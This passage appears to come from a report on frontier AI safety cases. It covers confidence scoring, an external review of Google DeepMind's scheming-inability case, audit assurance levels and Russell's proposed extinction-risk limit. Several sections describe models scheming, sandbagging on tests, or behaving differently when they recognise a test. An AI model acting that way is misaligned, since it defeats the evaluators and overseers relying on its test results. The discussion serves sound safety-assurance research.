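Whole safety cases are much larger. Six published ones from other industries contain 110 pieces of evidence on average, according to *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026). If a case depended on 110 independent items, each held with 99% confidence, multiplying those confidences would give 33% confidence in the whole case. Reaching 95% would require about 99.95% confidence in every item.

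Both methods also penalise thoroughness. If the developer adds a claim that no employee will misuse the model, and is 98% sure of it, the case improves but scores lower than an otherwise identical case that overlooks this risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both calculations, but in December 2025 they wrote that they "no longer recommend them for general use". Their new method depends on why an argument has several sub-claims. Some arguments need every sub-claim to be true, while others give several different reasons to believe the same thing, in which case confidence can rise.

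For instance, the developer might be 90% sure that the safeguards will hold and 80% sure that the model lacks the knowledge to be of much help even without them. Either is enough for sub-claim A. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so confidence in A is 98%. If the same mistake could make both wrong, the developer can count on only 90%, the higher of the two figures.

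### Looking for defeaters until none is left

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a different basis for confidence in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which gave its name to their method. It relates confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that people have considered and dealt with. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, set out the assessment in detail:

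1. The developer builds a positive case in which every step follows logically from the claims and evidence below it.
2. The developer and its critics look for defeaters and try to settle each one.
3. Someone assesses the doubts that remain and explicitly accepts or rejects the risk they carry.

The work is finished when the justification is "indefeasible", meaning that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". An open defeater against a claim leaves that claim, and every claim that depends on it, unsupported. The developer in the example has two open defeaters against sub-claim A, so its top claim is unsupported, whatever number a reviewer calculates.

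The developer could answer the doubt about skill by hiring people who have beaten other companies' safeguards, or by offering a large public reward for a working attack. The doubt about test behaviour is harder to settle because the model might recognise that the new experiment, too, is a test.

If the developer can't resolve the doubt, it may treat it as a residual doubt and judge how likely the problem is and how much harm it would do. Barrett and colleagues found this difficult for new kinds of attack. A developer can promise to watch for them after release, but it can't easily estimate how many it would miss when nobody knows what they will look like.

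Deciding which doubts are "credible" also takes judgement, and a search for doubts may end because the searchers have run out of ideas. Barrett and colleagues therefore want people inside and outside the company to attack the safety case, much as a prosecutor challenges a defence lawyer. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers had no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

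*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes "Baconian probability", a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters and the total, so 9|10 means nine of ten are resolved. Despite its name, the score isn't a 90% probability. A developer could resolve nine trivial doubts, leave open the one about test behaviour, and still report 9|10. Finding another serious doubt would lower the score to 9|11, which gives the developer a reason to stop looking.

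Bloomfield and Rushby also warned of a more basic difficulty with AI. A safety case written after a system exists has to explain why the system is safe, and they thought this may be infeasible for machine learning because such systems lack a design that could supply the reasons. An aircraft engineer can explain what a backup valve is for, while the developer of a language model has mostly trained it and then observed what it does.

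### Asking experts for the probabilities

Any numerical score needs probabilities for the claims at the bottom of the tree, and many of these can only come from judgement. In the Delphi method, experts estimate the probabilities separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their estimates over several rounds. Working separately at first makes them less likely to all follow the most senior person.

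Barrett and colleagues replaced the human experts with fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which played roles such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points.

The researchers first tested this panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Its probabilities matched the outcomes better than the site's own forecasts did. They then asked it about defeaters in the cyberattack case. It gave a 67% probability that developers would have incentives not to shut a model down and a 19% probability that a model would scheme and get around fine-tuning.

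When the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, the answers usually varied by only four to seven points. They counted this as an advantage over human panels, whose answers are harder to reproduce. But fifty copies of one model learned from the same data and probably share the same blind spots, even when they imitate different professions. If the model is wrong about scheming, repeating the exercise will reproduce the error. The Metaculus test is better evidence, though its questions about elections and company announcements are very different from the question of whether a safeguard will fail.

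### How far evidence favours a claim over its rival

A reviewer may be very confident in a claim for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Someone who was 95% sure of the safeguards before the tests and 96% sure afterwards has learned very little from 3,000 attempts. Confirmation measures separate what the evidence contributed from what the reviewer already believed.

One of them, named after the statistician I. J. Good, compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

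log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here C is the claim that no real attacker can beat the safeguards, and E is the evidence that all 3,000 attempts failed. If C is true, the testers are certain to fail. If C is false, the result depends on how good the testers are. Weak ones might have a 50% chance of failing anyway, and strong ones only a 1% chance. For a reviewer who starts out 50% sure of C, the figures are:

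| | Weak testers | Strong testers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 3,000 failures if C is true | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of 3,000 failures if C is false | 50% | 1% |
| Good's measure (base-10 logarithm) | 0.3 | 2 |
| Confidence in C afterwards | 67% | 99% |
| Gain in confidence (Eells's measure) | 17 points | 49 points |

With strong testers, the same 3,000 failed attempts are therefore a hundred times more likely if the claim is true than if its rival is, but with weak testers they are only twice as likely. The doubt about test behaviour also weakens the evidence, because a model that always refuses during tests would produce 3,000 failed attempts whether or not ordinary users could get past its refusals.

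These measures also help a developer decide what to do next. A second piece of evidence adds the most when, given the first, it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Another 3,000 attempts by the same weak testers would add almost nothing, because people who lacked the skill the first time would probably fail again. A week of testing by a team that uses completely different methods could add much more.

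The 50% and the 1% are still guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how high a measure must be for the evidence to be good enough. The method's main benefit may be that it makes reviewers ask whether they would have seen the same result anyway.

### Whether the numbers deserve any trust

In 2017 two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, examined techniques others had proposed for calculating confidence and found that some could produce implausible results. Proponents usually illustrated a technique with an example instead of testing it in a controlled experiment or against the historical record. Barrett and colleagues quote Graydon and Holloway's conclusion that such methods "require further validation before they should be recommended" for decisions about critical systems.

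Many practitioners are also sceptical. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce a complicated body of evidence to a single figure. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which model how claims depend on each other, and said that experts had supplied useful estimates for them.

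Bloomfield and Rushby originally expected their method to escape the criticism because they scored only arguments that had already passed a logical check, and scored them cautiously. They also conceded that the scores meant little in absolute terms and were best used to compare arguments. They now say that their new method avoids the counterexamples Graydon and Holloway published. That is an improvement, but the method could still give wrong results for real systems, and only the kind of testing that Graydon and Holloway asked for would show whether it does.

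Expressing confidence only in words has risks too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on reassuring numerical estimates while engineers worried about seals in cold weather. They recommend numbers as a supplement to logical checks and the search for defeaters.

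Graydon and Holloway had also seen no evidence that the methods would be practical for large safety cases. Diemert and Weber took up this question in June 2026. They modelled a case of about 350 claims and pieces of evidence and estimated the work for three methods:

| Method | Decisions in the worst case | Hours in a typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates disbelief from lack of evidence | 1,716 | 26 |
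| Certus, which uses verbal levels of belief | 10,141 | 13 |

Two or three days of work seems modest for assessing a dangerous system, but the typical figures assume that software fills in sensible defaults for four out of five steps and that a reviewer needs five minutes to judge each piece of evidence. Diemert and Weber, who developed Certus, say they based the five-minute figure on intuition. Because the modelled case has 132 pieces of evidence, these judgements account for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. Some would take longer than five minutes, such as deciding whether 3,000 failed attempts are representative of what a determined attacker would do.

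### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A real review takes far longer. Stephen Barrett, who led the 2025 work, and five others spent about four person-months reviewing a safety case Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They report the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and how it is being used. The company then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

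The reviewers used the reasoning behind confirmation measures to rate the evidence, but they gave their ratings in words because many of the test results overlapped and they thought the necessary probabilities were too subjective to publish. They found *moderate* confirmation that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on the company's tests. They found only *weak* confirmation of the claim that matters, which is that the model lacked these abilities in actual use.

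The argument needs only one ability to be missing, but its two reasons both rest on tests of behaviour, so they are less independent than they appear. A model that deliberately did badly on tests (sandbagging) could make both reasons fail together, and the reviewers found no proof that this had not happened. In their view, behavioural tests alone can't justify a decision with such high stakes.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth, citing two failures in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of runaway orders that cost it more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike example is strong. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial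 harm, so it shows how quickly ordinary checks can fail but is not a true counterexample.

The reviewers gave no overall confidence rating, because Google DeepMind had listed several defeaters without resolving them or explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable, and under Assurance 2.0 there is little point in rating an unfinished case. Their review may be harsh on the company. They could not tell whether it had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They also praised the document as unusually explicit about its argument and its weaknesses, which gave them more to criticise than a vaguer one would have.

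A polished safety case can also hide that none of the decision-makers understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is becoming more likely as companies hurry and use AI to write their documents. They propose that decision-makers sign a statement of what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it, and revise it when challenged. The researchers have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

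### Levels of audit assurance

Older industries often grade the rigour of the work instead of calculating confidence in each safety case. Industrial control systems have Safety Integrity Levels from 1 to 4, and aircraft software has Design Assurance Levels from E to A. The more harm a failure could do, the higher the level and the more checking the standard requires. Frontier AI has no equivalent standard.

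*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. The levels rate how far people can rely on an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing.

| Level | The auditor's work | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
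|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on the company's statements | No glaring problems appeared in that system | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | The company followed its stated practices in the areas examined | Problems in other areas, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
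| 3: high | Monitors the whole company for years, with full access to its models | The company's claims are very likely true, for example that it has no large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Verifies continuously with several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The claims hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

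Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable immediately and level 2 by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, with enough investment. From level 3 up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

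This scheme defines "assurance" more precisely than most of the laws and bills do. A law that required a level 2 audit would specify how much access the auditor must have and how much checking it must do before giving an opinion. The law would still have to state what the auditor must find before the company could release its model.

A level 1 auditor of the developer with 3,000 failed attempts would run some attacks of its own and largely take the company's word for the rest. At level 2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the attempts, look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, and check that the company had tested the same model it released. At level 3, continuous monitoring should reveal a later change that made the results out of date. At level 4, the auditor could be confident that the company had not falsified its records.

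Higher levels mostly remove doubts about the company's honesty and competence. They do less to address the limits of the science. Brundage and colleagues accept that unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques could remain even at level 3. An auditor could be almost certain that all 3,000 attempts took place as described and still not know whether a more skilled attacker would have succeeded.

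## Proposed numerical limits on the probability of catastrophe

A numerical limit sets the maximum acceptable probability of a defined harm, whereas audit levels and confidence scores rate the evidence behind a safety claim. The best-known limit for AI comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell thinks the chance of AI causing human extinction should be no more than about 1 in 100 million a year. Other researchers also want a numerical limit but have mostly left regulators or developers to choose it.

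### Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million

Russell argued for the principle before he attached this figure to it. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) told senators that providers of nuclear power, aircraft, medicines and sandwiches must show that they meet safety criteria before they sell anything. He said AI developers should do the same, and if they couldn't, "so be it". But he conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. Five months later, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) again put the onus on developers and called "safe" too ill-defined to serve as a requirement.

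Stuart Russell gave a figure in a deposition on 2 December 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the extinction risk that humanity would accept as reasonable "would be closer to 1 in 100 million per year", as quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He wanted confidence that the risk from AI was no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards.

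The same day, the Future of Life Institute released a scorecard of AI companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Russell asking those companies for proof that they can reduce "the annual risk of control loss" to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements".

Russell proposes the same limit, 1 in 100 million, for loss of control in one statement and for extinction in another. Losing control of an AI system would not necessarily lead to extinction, since people might regain control or survive under the system. If one loss of control in ten ended in extinction, a limit of 1 in 100 million on losing control would mean a limit of 1 in a billion on extinction. Russell asks for "proof" in one statement and "confidence" in the other, but doesn't say how sure anyone must be that the risk is below the limit.

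The jury in Musk's case was not going to hear about the figure, because the judge told lawyers before the testimony that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

### The nuclear comparison

In a newspaper interview in late 2025, Russell argued that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion (Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*).

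Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that in Munich in January 2026, Russell put the accepted risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million a year and the acceptable risk of extinction at 1 in 100 million. The meltdown figure was ten times his earlier one, but the extinction figure was unchanged, so he probably wasn't calculating one from the other. Extinction is much worse than a meltdown, but the argument gives no basis for deciding whether the limit should be 10, 100 or a million times lower.

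Both meltdown figures are also stricter than the usual regulatory benchmark. US regulators have long used 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. The designers of some newer reactors calculate risks closer to Russell's figures, but the law doesn't require every plant to be that safe.

In Delhi in February 2026, Russell asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence" (NDTV, *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). According to an unsigned summary, *AI Safety Concerns Highlighted at New Delhi Summit*, he cited a level of 1 in 10 million a year for nuclear power and complained that none is specified for AI. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, quotes him accusing governments of letting companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth.

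Russell gave a stricter answer in an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), saying that the acceptable level of risk for human extinction would presumably be "zero". The interviewer objected that countries accept a risk above zero from weapons, and Russell agreed. No powerful technology could meet a limit of literally zero, so 1 in 100 million is better read as his working limit.

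### The asteroid comparison

The natural background gives a more direct route to the number. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid at about 1 in a million per century. Spread over a hundred years, that is 1 in 100 million a year, exactly Russell's limit. (Ord's "existential catastrophe" includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.)

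The result depends heavily on which hazards one includes. Ord's estimate for all natural risks together is a hundred times higher than for asteroids alone. It is also possible to ignore individual hazards and use only humanity's record of survival, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) does. Nature has failed to wipe people out in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, then gives:

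(0 + 1) / (100 + 2) ≈ 1% per century

*ARCHES* calls this method naive and treats 1% as an upper bound. Starting the count 300,000 years ago, when our species appeared, would lower the estimate to about 1 in 3,000 per century.

| Benchmark | Chance per century | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids (Ord) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| All natural risks (Ord) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
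| Survival over 300,000 years (upper estimate) | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Nuclear war (Ord) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Survival over 10,000 years (upper estimate) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

Russell's own estimate of the natural background risk varies too. According to Summify, a site that summarises podcasts by machine, he put it at between 1 in 500 million and 1 in a billion a year in a December 2025 episode. A limit of 1 in 100 million would then allow AI to pose five to ten times the natural risk, although in the deposition he had asked for a risk "comparable or better".

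The best argument for using natural risk as the standard is that an added risk no bigger than the natural one would at most double a danger that people already live with, mostly without noticing. But nobody agreed to the risk from asteroids, and tolerating a hazard that was always there doesn't oblige anyone to accept a new one of the same size from a company.

### Converting present estimates to a yearly risk

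Russell says the risk from AI is already far over his limit. His limit is for one year, but most published estimates of extinction risk cover a decade or a century, or give no period, so comparing them with his limit takes some care.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. If the chance is exactly 10% and the same every year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving all ten years. The yearly risk is therefore:

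1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or 1.05%

Dividing 1.05% by 1 in 100 million gives about 1.05 million. On Hubinger's estimate, then, the risk is about a million times Russell's limit.

Russell has given different figures for how far AI risk exceeds an acceptable limit. In Munich he said that humanity was off by a factor of 10 million, a figure that comes from comparing a 10% risk with no date to a yearly limit. That would be right only if the whole 10% fell within a single year. In the newspaper interview he said that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which is easier to defend. A 10% chance spread over a century is about 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 times a limit of 1 in 100 million and a million times a limit of 1 in a billion.

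Spreading the risk evenly across years is also a simplification, because most of it might arrive in the year that somebody builds a much more capable system. A developer could then stay under a yearly limit for nine years and far exceed it in the tenth, so a regulator would have to assess in advance what a training project might lead to.

The conclusion holds up well under other assumptions. A 5% risk spread over a century is about 51,000 times the limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of extinction risk and economic growth, lists a figure below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about AI doom. Even 0.01% over a century would be 1 in a million a year, which is 100 times the limit. AI meets Russell's limit only if its chance of causing extinction this century is below about 1 in a million.

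### Proposals that leave the number open

In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and co-authors proposed that regulators set thresholds for major security risks. Developers would bear the burden of proof and have to present evidence that their activities keep the risks below those thresholds.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung are more cautious about relying on such thresholds. They observe that other industries set limits on risk itself, while AI companies rely on capability thresholds. Their example of a risk limit, which leaves the numbers unspecified, is that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points.

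Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set their capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. For instance, a company might decide to tolerate a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack, work out that a model able to guide a novice through a particular step would exceed this, and test for that ability. It would need a new risk estimate only when it revised the test. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

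SaferAI, a French nonprofit, proposed a similar method in a 2025 framework for developers. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as the probability of a given severity of harm over a given period. It then translates the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. If a model scores above the first threshold on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must be effective enough to meet the second. Readers can check both measurements, but their link to the original probability depends entirely on the developer's risk model. The framework is more about how to use a risk tolerance than about what the tolerance should be.

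Also in 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called on companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, who recalled in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of the bomb destroying the earth had been more than about 3 in a million. That limit is about 300 times looser than Russell's if the first test is counted as a year's worth of risk.

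Tegmark borrowed the calculation but did not propose a limit. He estimated the constant at around 90%, so almost any limit would have ruled out building such an AI. He wanted companies to calculate the constant because, on the argument summarised in Improve the News' *AI Firms Urged to Assess Risks to Prevent Loss of Control*, governments will find the political will to impose safety standards only once companies have done so.

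Anthony Aguirre, also of the Future of Life Institute, would make the limit depend on the kind of system. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sorts AI by whether it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two of them would need a safety case that keeps the risk of major harm "below authorized levels". A system strong in all three would also need official approval before training and a guarantee that the risk is within bounds. Training above a set amount of computing power would be prohibited until countries agreed to lift the cap. The authorities would still have to choose the "authorized levels".

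| Proposal | Limit | Harm | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | 1 in 100 million a year | Extinction, or loss of control | Not specified; probably all AI |
| Wasil and co-authors | Set by regulators | Major security risks | A developer's activities |
| Koessler and colleagues | Blanks, X and Y | For example, damage from cybercrime | The increase in risk from one system |
| SaferAI | Set case by case | Harm of a stated severity | A developer's models, over a period |
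| Tegmark | None, only a calculation | Loss of control | Superintelligence |
| Aguirre | "Authorized levels" | Major harm | Each system, by tier |

### One limit shared among many developers

Russell's comparison with asteroids makes sense only as a limit on the combined risk from all AI, because people care about their total chance of extinction. But he demanded proof from individual companies. If each company may impose risk up to the limit, the total risk grows with the number of companies.

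Suppose twelve developers each run five frontier models in a given year. For small risks, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is at most the sum of the separate chances:

| The limit of 1 in 100 million applies to | Largest total risk per year |
|---|---|
| All AI together | 1 in 100 million |
| Each of 12 developers | 1 in 8.3 million |
| Each of 60 models | 1 in 1.7 million |

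At such a low limit, it matters little whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together, since even 1 in 1.7 million is thousands of times below present estimates. But under a looser limit, sixty models that each carried an independent risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would together have a 5.8% yearly chance of at least one catastrophe, even though each model complied.

Nuclear regulators have the same problem, since their benchmark applies to one reactor and the world has more than 400. They can accept it because a meltdown in one country leaves most of the world intact, so the total is a count of separate accidents, whereas humanity can go extinct only once.

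A limit for each use of a model would be even harder to set. At a billion uses a day, keeping the total probability of catastrophe below 1 in 100 million a year would require a limit of about 1 in 37 quintillion per use (a quintillion is a billion billion).

The obvious solution is for a regulator to set a total risk budget and divide it, so that each of the twelve developers would get 1 in 1.2 billion. Someone would then have to decide whether a newcomer takes its share from the others, and whether a developer with a safer model may sell its unused share to one with a riskier model. A model whose weights anyone can download would keep using part of the budget every year, since nobody can recall it. A national regulator also can't assign shares to foreign developers, whose models add to the same total risk.

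Adding up the risks of separate models can overstate or understate the total. If all sixty models share one flaw, the total may be much closer to the risk of a single model. But if each developer studies only its own model, the sum may omit dangers that arise only when many AI systems interact, or when competition leads every company to rush.

### What the limit should cover

Russell's figure does not cover a biological attack that kills 10,000 people, because humanity would survive. A developer whose expert testers failed 3,000 times to get help with a biological weapon might therefore meet an extinction limit and still pose an intolerable risk of a smaller disaster. This is a good reason to set a risk level for each type of consequence, as Russell asked in Delhi.

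Since 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has regarded an industrial site as intolerably dangerous if the chance of an accident there killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. By coincidence, California's definition of catastrophic risk also starts at about 50 deaths. An AI developer could adopt the British limit directly, although it was set for sites such as chemical plants, which mainly endanger people nearby, while an AI model could endanger anyone.

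The harm also needs a tighter definition than it usually gets. Engineers often calculate risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies this formula to the extinction debate and finds that neither the hazard nor the harm is well defined, because "AI" is not a precise term and it is unclear which outcomes count as "similarly bad" to extinction. This vagueness may not matter much in a warning, but it would in a legal limit, because two assessors could look at the same model and count different outcomes as breaches.

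### Reasons to set a number

People already demand low risks from other dangerous products. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor, and asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing such odds before take-off. The comparison doesn't set a specific limit for AI, but anyone who thinks AI deserves a much looser limit than these products has to justify it.

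A numerical limit would also move the choice of how much risk to accept to people with the authority to make it. When a company decides that a risk is "acceptable", it makes a value judgment and an engineering judgment at once, and outsiders can't easily tell which one they disagree with. A legislature could debate whether 1 in a million is too high without understanding how a language model works. Engineers would then have the narrower job of estimating whether a model meets the limit. In the interview with Whitworth, Russell asked what gives people who want to build AI as fast as possible the right to risk everyone's extinction "without asking us". Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limit.

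That argument is incomplete because a national legislature represents only some of the people exposed to a worldwide risk. If Congress chose a limit of 1 in 10,000, people in Kenya or Brazil would bear most of the same risk with no vote on it.

A breach would also be easier to see than under a verbal standard. With a limit of 1 in 100 million, or even 1 in 1,000, Hubinger's estimate would at least be evidence of a breach, and Anthropic would have to explain why it disagreed with him. The drawback is that staff who know a published estimate could halt their employer's work may stop publishing estimates, unless the law requires someone independent to produce them.

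### Arbitrary comparisons

Critics can fairly object that the answer depends on the comparison chosen. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year allows an average of about 82 deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people. Britain's limit for industrial sites allows an average of 0.01 deaths a year, assuming the accident kills exactly 50 people. Scaling the British limit down in proportion to the number of deaths would give an extinction limit of about 1 in 820 billion a year, thousands of times stricter than Russell's.

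*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent's paper on particle colliders, derives a still stricter limit from British policy on radioactive waste. That policy did not accept a risk above 1 in a million a year of killing about five people. If the death of everyone on earth is treated as proportionally worse, the limit falls to about 10^-15 a year, or 1 in a million billion. Kent thinks even that is far too high, because most people are more averse to one enormous disaster than to many small ones with the same expected number of deaths.

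Someone who wanted a lenient limit could cite *ARCHES*'s upper bound on natural risk, 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 100 billion times higher than Kent's figure. Calculation alone can't determine which is correct, because that depends on whether the deaths of eight billion people are eight billion times as bad as one death, or worse, and on how much future generations count.

Still, the objection is weaker than it seems. Speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary, but a country needs them. More importantly, a yearly risk of 1.05% is over a hundred times the most lenient figure here, so people who accept Hubinger's estimate can conclude that the risk is too high without settling which comparison to use. The choice matters for people who think the risk is around 1 in a million a year, which would pass the lenient test and fail Russell's.

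### False precision

Another objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with a limit. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among audience members who were asked a similar question before a Harvard event. The gap shows how much an average depends on who is asked. It doesn't show that opinion has shifted, because the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and the question was worded slightly differently.

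In the deposition, Russell said he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from, and that the risk was very hard to quantify, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. On this view, a developer that can't say whether the risk is 10% or 1 in a billion has not met the limit, just as an aircraft maker that can't calculate a wing's strength has not shown that the wing will hold.

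Critics may object that requiring developers to show a risk as low as 1 in 100 million amounts to a ban, since none could get permission however safe its model was. They have a point if no method can show a risk that low, but whether the number is right is a separate question. A looser limit, such as 1 in 1,000, would give developers something to aim for, but it would also permit a risk that Russell considers outrageous.

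The imprecision matters less when an estimate is far from the limit. A scale that is wrong by ten kilograms can still show that a car is too heavy for a footbridge, but not whether one more person can cross. If developers came close to the limit, many decisions would be too close for such imprecise estimates to settle.

### Large benefits as a reason to accept more risk

The most radical objection is that any limit near 1 in 100 million would cause more deaths than it prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal disease than playing Russian roulette, because people now alive will otherwise die of ageing or other causes.

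Bostrom begins with a simple comparison. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years. Building it increases their expected lifespan if:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

Here *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. The inequality holds for any *p* below about 97%. It compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so Bostrom does not conclude that society should accept a 97% risk. His fuller models allow for a more useful comparison, with waiting while the technology becomes safer. In these models, the best course is often to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pause briefly before using it fully.

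A rough calculation shows how far this is from Russell's position. About 60 million people die each year, 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. Delaying it by a year then saves more people now alive than it lets die if the delay cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. A cut from 10% to 9% would justify the delay because it saves 82 million lives on average. Once the risk is down to 1 in 10,000, even removing it completely would save only 820,000, while up to 60 million people could die during another year of waiting. On these assumptions, continuing to wait for a risk of 1 in 100 million would be a very bad choice.

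The result depends on counting only people who are alive today. If humanity's survival also matters for the sake of later generations, waiting looks much better. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* considers a case where a year's delay lowers the risk from AI by about 1% and raises natural existential risk by 0.0001%. Delay still lowers the total risk when nuclear war and climate change are included. The calculation leaves out people who die of old age during the delay, because their deaths don't threaten humanity's survival.

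*The Economics of p(doom)* also treats the limit as the result of a trade-off, in this case the probability of catastrophe that a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. The permitted risk would therefore rise with the promised benefit, as it would under the benefits test in the July FRONTIER Act. This trade-off is harder to defend than most when the risk is extinction, because those who lose can't be compensated afterwards and many of them would not have agreed to the risk.

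Russell's best reply is that much of the benefit doesn't require the dangerous kind of AI. He told Handelsblatt that perhaps the most important AI result of recent years, the prediction of protein structures, came from specialised models that have little to do with human-level general intelligence. A strict limit on general systems would not affect such models. If narrow AI can deliver most of the medical progress that Bostrom hopes for, waiting would cause far fewer than 60 million deaths a year. But if only superintelligence can cure ageing, supporters of Russell's limit have to defend it mainly on behalf of people who are not yet born or who never agreed to the risk.

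## Whether a very small probability can be shown

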